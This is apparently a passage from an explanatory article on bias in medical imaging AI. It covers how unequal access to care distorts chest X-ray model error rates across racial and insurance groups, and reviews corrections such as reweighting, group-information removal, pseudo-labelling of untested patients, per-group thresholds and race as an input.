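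Glocker and colleagues tested how much of the gaps in error rates between racial groups came from the make-up of the groups. In MIMIC, 38% of Black patients' scans had the label "no finding", compared with 29% of white patients' scans, and Black patients were younger on average. The researchers drew new test sets from the existing images so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. This removed part of the gaps.

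Differences in age and prevalence therefore contributed to the gaps, but the test does not show what caused those differences. Access to care may affect who gets an X-ray and at what age. Resampling also equalises only the recorded rate of disease, so if doctors missed more disease in one group, the new test set would still contain those missed diagnoses.

### Ranking and error rates in 117 models

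A model can have different error rates in two groups because it ranks patients less accurately in one group or because it generally gives that group lower scores. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested which explanation applies to chest X-rays. They used nine public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, producing 117 models. Each model had a single threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

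The researchers then compared racial groups separately within MIMIC, from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert, from Stanford. For each measure, they subtracted the lowest group's value from the highest. Chance alone makes this difference greater than zero, so they repeatedly sampled patients at random to estimate how large it would be if the groups were equal.

| | MIMIC | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
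| Median difference in AUC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

Sensitivity did not differ significantly by race in either hospital. But in 60 MIMIC models, about twice as many as expected by chance, the group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity. Among MIMIC patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. These differences would be expected if the models generally gave Hispanic patients lower scores. They also resemble the 2021 pattern of more missed disease and fewer false alarms.

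The choice of encoder made little difference to the racial gap in false positive rates. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and also tried one with random, untrained weights. The median gap within hospitals was 9.6 percentage points with the race-balanced encoders, 9.3 with the random one and 9.2 with the public ones. A poorly trained encoder is therefore an unlikely cause of the gap. But all the classifiers learned from the same kind of labels, so a problem with the labels could affect every model. The models also shared test patients, so the 107 significant results are far from independent.

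The AUC result is less conclusive than a count of zero suggests, because the test could have missed moderate differences in ranking. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers added random noise to one group's scores. When the noise produced a median AUC difference of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time, and at 0.042 only 25% of the time.

Missed diagnoses could also leave the AUC almost unchanged. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.85 in every group, and 16 of every 100 patients in one group are sick. If doctors miss 4 of those 16 at random, the 88 patients labelled healthy include those 4. The model ranks a patient with a recorded diagnosis above one of the 4 only half the time, so the measured AUC is (84 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.5)/88, or about 0.83. Missing a quarter of the group's cases would therefore lower the AUC by less than 0.02, too little for the study to detect.

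The results suggest that developers who find a racial gap should examine the threshold before building a new model. As Lotfinia and colleagues say, the results do not identify access as the cause. A group's scores can be lower because its X-rayed patients have less disease, because doctors recorded less of the disease they had, or because the images came from different machines. Poor access could raise or lower the scores. People who can't get a clinic appointment may go to an emergency department with minor problems and have normal X-rays, or they may wait until their disease is severe.

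Insurance, a more direct measure of access than race, gave a less clear result. Within hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of the 117 models. When the researchers compared patients in the same age band, only 18 models still showed a significant difference. Age probably explains much of the original gap, since people aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of Medicare patients' X-rays but only 28% of Medicaid patients'. Splitting patients by age also made the groups smaller, so any remaining difference was harder to detect.

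### Comparing similar patients

Comparing patients within one hospital removes differences between hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUC, but none did within either hospital. Pooling had partly turned a comparison of racial groups into a comparison of hospitals, because all the Hispanic patients in the test data were from Boston and most of the Asian patients were from Stanford.

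However, patients at the same hospital may have waited different lengths of time to get there, so this comparison cannot rule out unequal access. It also needs to count patients rather than images, because one person may have many X-rays. When the researchers assigned race at random, treating every image as independent still gave an apparent difference in false positive rate in 52% of tests. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%.

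Comparing groups at equal severity tests whether differences in severity, such as those caused by late diagnosis, account for a gap. The cancer detector described earlier seemed to work better for group B only because more of B's cancers were advanced, and the gap disappears when the results are split by stage. But the comparison can't show whether B's cancers were more advanced because they were diagnosed later or because they grew faster. If a gap remained at equal severity, the cause could be the model, the labels or a difference in how the disease looks.

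The same approach can reveal mistakes in the labels if researchers have a measure of disease that doesn't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite a study that used breathing tests to measure the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways, and found racial differences in underdiagnosis at every level of severity. But the measure has to work equally well in each group, and the earlier examples of pulse oximeters and the heart hormone BNP show that some measures may not.

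Severity is often unknown before a scan, but a patient's earlier records give some idea of their risk. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used hospital discharge notes in MIMIC to estimate the chance that each patient's next X-ray would show each of 13 findings. The estimates used no images and had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the finding.

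An image model performed worse among patients whose estimated risk before the scan was high. Its AUC for detecting fluid in the lungs was 0.90 in the lowest-risk quarter of patients and 0.81 in the highest. But at a shared threshold, sensitivity was higher in the highest-risk quarter because the model gave those patients higher scores overall. Two groups with different risks before the scan could therefore have different error rates even if the model treated equally risky patients alike.

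Wang and colleagues also paired patients who had a finding with patients who did not but had almost the same estimated risk. This reduced the AUC for a collapsed lung from 0.88 to 0.72. In another test, they kept all the patients but gave each one the weight

w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c),

where y is the patient's label and c is the risk estimated from the notes. If 20% of all patients have a disease, a sick patient whose notes suggested a 5% risk counts four times, and one whose notes suggested a 40% risk counts half. After weighting, the notes no longer help to predict the disease. The AUC fell for all 13 findings, but significantly for only six.

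The model may have relied on signs of a patient's medical history in the image, or healthy patients with a high estimated risk may have X-rays that are harder to read. Wang and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. They also did not compare racial or insurance groups, although a developer could use their method to do so. Patients with the same estimated risk may still have had unequal access to care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses in their notes and may seem healthier than they are. The study also left out people with no earlier hospital stay.

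### Shortcut testing

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict its training labels but is unreliable elsewhere. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests for shortcuts by training a network to predict both the disease and a characteristic such as the patient's age. Researchers can make the network encode more or less information about age by changing how the age task influences training. They train 125 versions this way and check whether those that encode more about age also have larger differences in error rates between ages.

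The table shows the rank correlation between the two, with signs arranged so that a positive number means more encoding goes with larger gaps.

| Condition | Characteristic | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Original | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age difference increased to 11 years | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age difference removed | −0.12 (not significant) |
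| Enlarged heart | Race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne | Age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

In the original lung data, patients with the condition were on average about three years older than those without it. The researchers left out some images to increase or remove this difference, and the test responded as it should. In detecting an enlarged heart, some versions of the model had smaller racial gaps and performed as well overall as the ordinary model, which suggests the gap was partly avoidable.

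The acne result shows why it is better to test for a shortcut than to guess. The model missed more acne in older people, but changing how much it encoded about age had no clear effect on this gap, so the gap probably had another cause. Other evidence had suggested a shortcut, since the model encoded age strongly and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients.

Shortcut testing gives better evidence about a model's behaviour than comparing error rates, because the researchers change the model and observe the effect. But it cannot determine why the characteristic correlates with the disease. Age could predict fluid around the lungs because of biology, because older people get more scans or, as in this experiment, because somebody removed images from the dataset. For race, the researchers assumed from the start that the correlation was similar to a spurious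 one. The test also uses the recorded labels to measure gaps between groups, so it can mislead if those labels are less accurate in one group.

### Searching for hidden subgroups

The tests above require a developer to know which groups to compare, but many datasets contain no information about income, distance to a clinic or delays in care. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an algorithm that looks for groups automatically. It clusters images using a general-purpose image model and the scores of the model being tested. The researchers applied it to a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert.

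The algorithm found 15 subgroups, in which sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. Grouping patients by recorded details such as sex, race and other findings gave a range of 39% to 60%. This comparison exaggerates the algorithm's advantage because the algorithm groups images partly by the model's own scores. It can put most of the high-scoring images together, and such a group will have high sensitivity and many false positives at any fixed threshold. The subgroup with 98% sensitivity also had a false positive rate of 98%.

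The subgroups were most strongly associated with how staff took the X-ray and whether the patient had a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and less strongly with race and sex. In one subgroup, patients had these devices and also needed an interpreter, which could be a barrier to care. The model's sensitivity was 37% for this subgroup, compared with 47% overall. The devices could also explain the lower sensitivity, so the association does not show that language caused it.

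Bissoto and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of any gap. They could describe subgroups only with the details in the dataset, and model performance differed considerably between some subgroups with similar descriptions. This kind of algorithm could group patients who entered care late if their images looked similar enough, but without a record of the delay, nobody would know what those patients had in common.

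## What each correction assumes and achieves

A developer who suspects that unequal access has distorted a model can change the training examples, the model's internal features, the labels, the threshold or the inputs. Jones and Glocker suggest a common target for all these corrections. An expert decides which causal paths in the data are unfair, and the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without those paths. Such data seldom exist, so every correction relies on an assumption about what they would look like.

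### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Resampling has a similar effect by copying some examples or dropping others. Both suit a prevalence disparity. In the mole example, the second group's clinic data contained 60 people with cancer and 180 without, or 25% with cancer, although the true share was 10%. Counting each person without cancer three times gives a weighted total of 60 with cancer and 540 without, or 10%.

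To set the weights, the developer has to know the true share from another source. If the 25% reflected a real biological difference, the same weights would introduce an error. The harmless moles that reached the clinic must also resemble those that didn't. In the example they differ, because most of the moles that reached the clinic had bled or itched. Counting them three times would teach the model that harmless moles in that group usually bleed or itch.

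Reweighting is less useful against late diagnosis. In the ultrasound example, 60 of 100 sick patients in one area had a small lump at the scan, compared with 10 of 100 in the other. Giving each of those 10 patients a weight of 13.5 would make the proportions match, but the model would still train on only 10 different small lumps. By a standard formula for weighted data, (Σw)²/Σw², the second area's 100 cases would carry about as much information as 26 unweighted ones. If the area had recorded no early cases, reweighting could not add any.

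*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared six training methods across 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from MIMIC. Ordinary models' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Resampling narrowed such gaps in some settings. GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to the group the model currently handles worst, could close the gap with a similar AUC. But the training and test images came from the same hospital and had the same kind of labels, so these results do not show that the models had corrected for unequal access.

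Balancing only the size of the groups achieves less. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on race-balanced data, the racial gap in false positive rates was 0.7 percentage points wider than with encoders trained on unbalanced data. Equalizing group sizes does not change the share of sick patients within each group, and the classifiers on top of the encoders still learned from unbalanced data.

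### Removing group information from the model

Fair representation learning aims to remove group membership from a model's internal features while keeping everything else. In a common version, one network learns to predict the patient's group from those features, and the main model learns to detect disease while making that prediction fail.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information either leaves the model unchanged or makes its predictions worse. They assume that an ordinary model learns whatever helps to predict the training labels and ignores the rest. Removal therefore changes the model only if the group features X_A tell it something about the label Y that the disease features X_Z do not.

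Removal is harmless if the remaining features, R, contain as much information about the test labels as the whole image does:

I(Y; R) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. Without group information, R depends only on X_Z, so it cannot contain more information about Y than X_Z does. The last term must then be zero, so group features add nothing in the test data. If the training and test data follow the same distribution, this leads to a contradiction, because group features would have to both help and not help.

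Removing group information averages the two groups' rules and does not recover the rule that equal access would produce. For the mole with an irregular edge, everyone would get a score of 37.5%, which is wrong for both groups while the access gap lasts. If appointments became easy to get, the correct score would be 25% for everyone. The averaged score would then be closer for the second group than a model's old estimate of 50%, but it would still be too high for both groups.

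The proof does not establish how large the harm is. Jones and colleagues also accept that removal might help when there is too little training data, by limiting what the model can learn. But most studies split one dataset at random into training and test images, which is the situation the proof covers. Testing this way can also make a useful correction look harmful, because the test labels have the same distortion as the training labels.

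To see what happens when conditions change, the researchers trained models 660 times on the 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic from the earlier mislabelling experiment. They treated the original data as unbiased and altered the data for half of the sick patients in one group. They blurred these patients' images to create a presentation disparity, deleted the patients to create a prevalence disparity, or relabelled them as healthy to create an annotation disparity. They then tested the models on unaltered data.

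Removal helped the altered group only after the blurring, and only where subgroup separability was high. It helped little with the other two disparities. Where separability was low, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the features that revealed the group were also features of the disease. When the researchers trained and tested on unaltered data, removal made no difference or did harm, as the proof predicts.

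Although late diagnosis is a presentation disparity, these results may not apply to it. Blurring adds a mark unrelated to the disease, while late diagnosis changes the disease features themselves, so its effects are harder to separate from the signs of disease. Insurance type may also be a poor candidate for removal, because models could predict it from normal chest X-rays with an AUC of only about 0.70, a level at which removal did harm in these experiments.

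### Methods for untested patients

Undertesting creates an annotation disparity when untested sick people are labeled "healthy". A developer could avoid these false labels by training only on tested patients, but doctors choose whom to test, so those patients may differ from everyone else.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing missing values and refitting the model:

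1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train another model to estimate each patient's chance of getting a test from their covariates and their group.
3. Use the test result as the label for tested patients, and the disease model's current estimate as the label for untested ones.
4. Retrain the disease model on everybody, with a penalty that lowers the estimates for untested patients who were likely to get a test. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

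In one round, the penalty lowers an untested patient's estimated risk from 30% to about 24% if the chance of a test was 80%, but only to about 29% if the chance was 10%. Patients whom doctors rarely test therefore move up relative to the others. This suits a model that ranks patients, but the penalty could make the estimated risks too low, and Chang and Wiens evaluated only the ranking.

The method assumes that tests are accurate, that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, and that disease risk does not depend on group membership once the covariates are known. The last assumption is doubtful where poor access also leaves incomplete records, because patients from different groups may then have the same recorded covariates but different risks.

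In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the people, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to get a test. Counting untested people as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. Expectation-maximisation raised it to 0.787, and training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815. But when the researchers varied how the covariates related to the disease, the AUC from training only on tested patients fell as low as 0.623, while the lowest for expectation-maximisation was 0.768. When very few people had a test, every method left large gaps between the groups.

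Chang and Wiens also used real records from 5,301 Black and white hospital patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing policies. In one of these settings, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels. Three rival methods had smaller median gaps between the groups, but all three had lower median AUCs. None of the models ranked patients well, and real doctors' testing decisions may be very different from the invented policies.

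Doctors also notice things that never enter the record, such as how ill a patient looks. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for this with a hidden variable that affects both the risk of disease and the chance of a test. Many answers then fit the data, because the untested patients might all be sick or all be healthy. To narrow the range, the developer adds two constraints by supplying the disease's prevalence in the whole population and naming at least one feature, such as height, that affects testing only through its effect on risk. This feature plays a similar role to the anchors in the severity models.

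They applied the method to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and 3% of those received a breast cancer diagnosis. Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimated risk rose with age and then fell, contrary to what is known about breast cancer. Britain does not routinely invite women under 50 for screening, so the younger women who had a mammogram were unusually likely to be at high risk. With prevalence fixed at 2%, the estimated risk rose with age as expected.

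Among women without a mammogram who later attended a follow-up visit, 4.1% of those in the highest-risk fifth developed breast cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest. The AUC was 0.63, about the same as for established breast cancer models. The model also estimated that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, but too few took part for a clear result.

The prevalence figure must be chosen carefully when access is unequal. In the published figures, about 1.5% of these women were diagnosed with cancer after a mammogram and almost none were diagnosed without one, so a true rate of 2% implies that roughly 1% of the untested women had cancer. If the study's volunteers were healthier than the general population, that 1% estimate is too high. National cancer statistics also count only diagnosed cases, so they may be too low for an underserved group.

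### Different thresholds

Suppose poor records lower every score in one group by 0.1. Lowering that group's threshold by 0.1 restores its error rates without retraining the model. This works for any disparity that shifts a group's scores without changing their order, as long as the labels used to choose the threshold are equally reliable in each group. If doctors have missed disease in one group, some correct flags there will look like false alarms, and a developer who tries to equalise false positive rates may raise that group's threshold when they should lower it.

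Separate thresholds also raise an ethical problem when one group really has more disease. Even if the scores are correct, equal error rates could require a threshold of 20% in one group and 30% in the other, so a patient with a 25% risk would get a follow-up test only if they belonged to the first group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI* found signs of this conflict in models that predict "no finding". Models with more equal error rates tended to have larger gaps between groups in calibration (how closely estimated risks match actual rates). The correlation between the two gaps was −0.64 for race and −0.85 for age.

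Anti-discrimination law in the United States and the European Union covers healthcare, so a hospital that set thresholds by race could face a claim that it treats equally ill patients differently. It is unclear whether a court would accept correcting a biased score as a justification. The hospital would also need to know each patient's group, and in England's lung screening programme, ethnicity was missing for about a third of eligible people.

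Setting a model's threshold by X-ray view does not require knowing the patient's race. Staff usually take the X-ray from behind if the patient can stand, and from the front if the patient is too ill to stand. The view can affect the model's scores, and the mix of views may differ between racial groups. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reduced a racial gap in missed disease by using a separate threshold for each view.

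This correction can remove only the part of a gap that comes from the mix of X-ray views. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant racial difference in false positive rates within hospitals in 114 of 117 models. When they compared only X-rays with the same view, the difference was still significant in 102. They did not test separate thresholds.

Local thresholds, like those in the tuberculosis programmes, adjust a model to a new machine or patient mix. They assume that the programme has reliable local test results. The same threshold applies to everyone at a site, so differences between groups there remain largely unchanged.

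### Race as an input

Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula based on a blood test. An older version raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports that some institutions have since removed race from their algorithms. Critics of including race object to judging a patient by a group average and worry that doctors will mistake race for a biological variable. But leaving race out may make predictions less accurate, which may harm minority patients most.

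The best argument for including race is that the quality of records varies with it. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in the United States and found that the availability and detail of family history differed by race, ethnicity, sex and language. A blank entry is less reassuring if nobody asked the patient about family history, but a model without race has to treat all blank entries alike.

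In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this with 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69.1% of whom were Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know it (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants.

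The researchers then compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history vary with it. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613. But the model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and including race made the estimates more accurate for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half when the model left race out and 74.4% when it included race. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, leaving race out would mean inviting fewer Black patients.

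Adding race had the opposite effect in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026). The study used 376,211 emergency department visits to a Boston hospital to predict whether each patient would be admitted. Race again hardly changed the AUC, which was about 0.84 with or without it, but it changed the error rates much more.

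| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits that led to admission | 43.4% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Sensitivity without race | 64.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| Sensitivity with race | 65.4% | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| False positive rate without race | 17.1% | 11.5% | 10.1% |
| False positive rate with race | 17.9% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

With race as an input, the model learned that doctors admit Black and Hispanic patients less often, and it gave these patients lower scores. In the test data for Black patients, it flagged about 730 fewer visits that led to admission and about 770 fewer that did not, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Licoppe and colleagues also copied visits by non-white patients until all groups were the same size. Adding race still lowered the average estimate by 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 for Hispanic patients, because copying visits does not change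 the share of each group's visits that led to admission.

These figures do not show whether the lower scores would harm anyone. Black and Hispanic patients may have been less ill on average, or doctors may have admitted them less readily when they were equally ill. In the second case, the model would repeat the unequal treatment. Its measured sensitivity would not reveal this, because a patient who needed a bed but did not get one counts as a correct negative.

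Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from their labels. One uses cancer registries, which record disease imperfectly, and the other uses admissions, which depend on a decision to admit the patient. Race can help a model interpret poor records when the label is close to the disease, but if the label depends on how doctors treat each group, race makes it easier for the model to copy that treatment. Zink and colleagues themselves warn about biased labels.

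A useful adjustment can still build the effects of unequal access into a model. Among participants with no known family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of colorectal cancer than white participants, and Zink and colleagues name unequal screening and access to care among the likely reasons. If access improved, part of this difference should disappear, and the model would overestimate Black patients' risk until someone refitted it.

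Direct measures of access would go out of date less easily, and they can distinguish between members of the same group. But with the data now available, they may not replace race completely. Family history remained less informative for Black participants after Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance, and when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer.

### Whether a correction survives at another site

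*The limits of fair medical imaging AI* also tested its MIMIC-trained models on five other chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but equal error rates across groups carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic examined, models with smaller error-rate gaps between groups on MIMIC tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps were only weakly related. The correlation between gaps on MIMIC and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, and −0.50 for a collapsed lung by sex and race combined.

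A gap between groups can also appear only when a model is tested on a new dataset. One ordinary model trained on CheXpert wrongly labeled sick men and sick women there "no finding" at nearly the same rate. When the model was tested on MIMIC, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women. A developer who checked the model only on CheXpert would have found no gap to correct.

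Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the first site was therefore a poor strategy. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and characteristic, models whose features contained the least group information had smaller gaps on average, and adversarial removal transferred best of the six methods. This is consistent with the proof that removal is futile, which covers only data that follow the same distribution as the training data. But these results measure the gap between groups, which can also shrink because the model gets worse for the group it served better. The researchers limited this risk by leaving out models with a much lower overall AUC at the first site. The evidence on race is also limited, because CheXpert was the only external dataset that recorded it.

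### Collecting better data

Corrections rely on assumptions about what the data leave out, so some of the money spent on them might do more good if hospitals used it to collect the missing data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of studies from 2015 to 2019 in which the data for imaging models came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 states contributed none. Most imaging datasets also lack the information that developers need to compare groups of patients.

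The most useful additions would be the dates of first symptoms, referral and diagnosis; the route to diagnosis; the stage of disease; and the patient's insurance and distance from care. With these, a developer could compare patients who waited equally long, or test a model separately on early and advanced disease. Some of this information has to come from patients. Self-reported conditions also improved the diabetes model described earlier.

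Early cases in underserved groups take more effort to find. In the late-referring area of the ultrasound example, a developer who wanted 60 patients with a small lump would need about 600 sick patients from ordinary referrals. A screening project in that area could find those 60 among fewer sick patients, and would also diagnose people earlier.

Testing a random sample of untested people would remove the need for several assumptions. In the earlier example of missing tests, 1.6% of untested people in the well-served group were sick, compared with 6.5% in the underserved group. If a hospital tested 200 untested people from each group, it would expect about three cases in the first and 13 in the second. That difference would be enough to show that counting all untested people as healthy affects the groups differently. Testing would cost much more for a rare disease or an invasive test.

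A hospital should also check a model on its own patients before using it. In 2024, according to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI*, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test a model at outside sites. Haoran Zhang, one of that study's lead authors, told MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. Training on local data helped the British COVID-19 model in Vietnam, but local records also reflect local gaps in access to care, so they need the same scrutiny as records from elsewhere.

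Small hospitals may not have enough cases to check a model's sensitivity in each group. With 50 sick patients from an underserved group, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and with 200 the margin is nearly six. Several hospitals could pool their results, provided they report each site separately and repeat the check when screening, referral rules or insurance coverage change.
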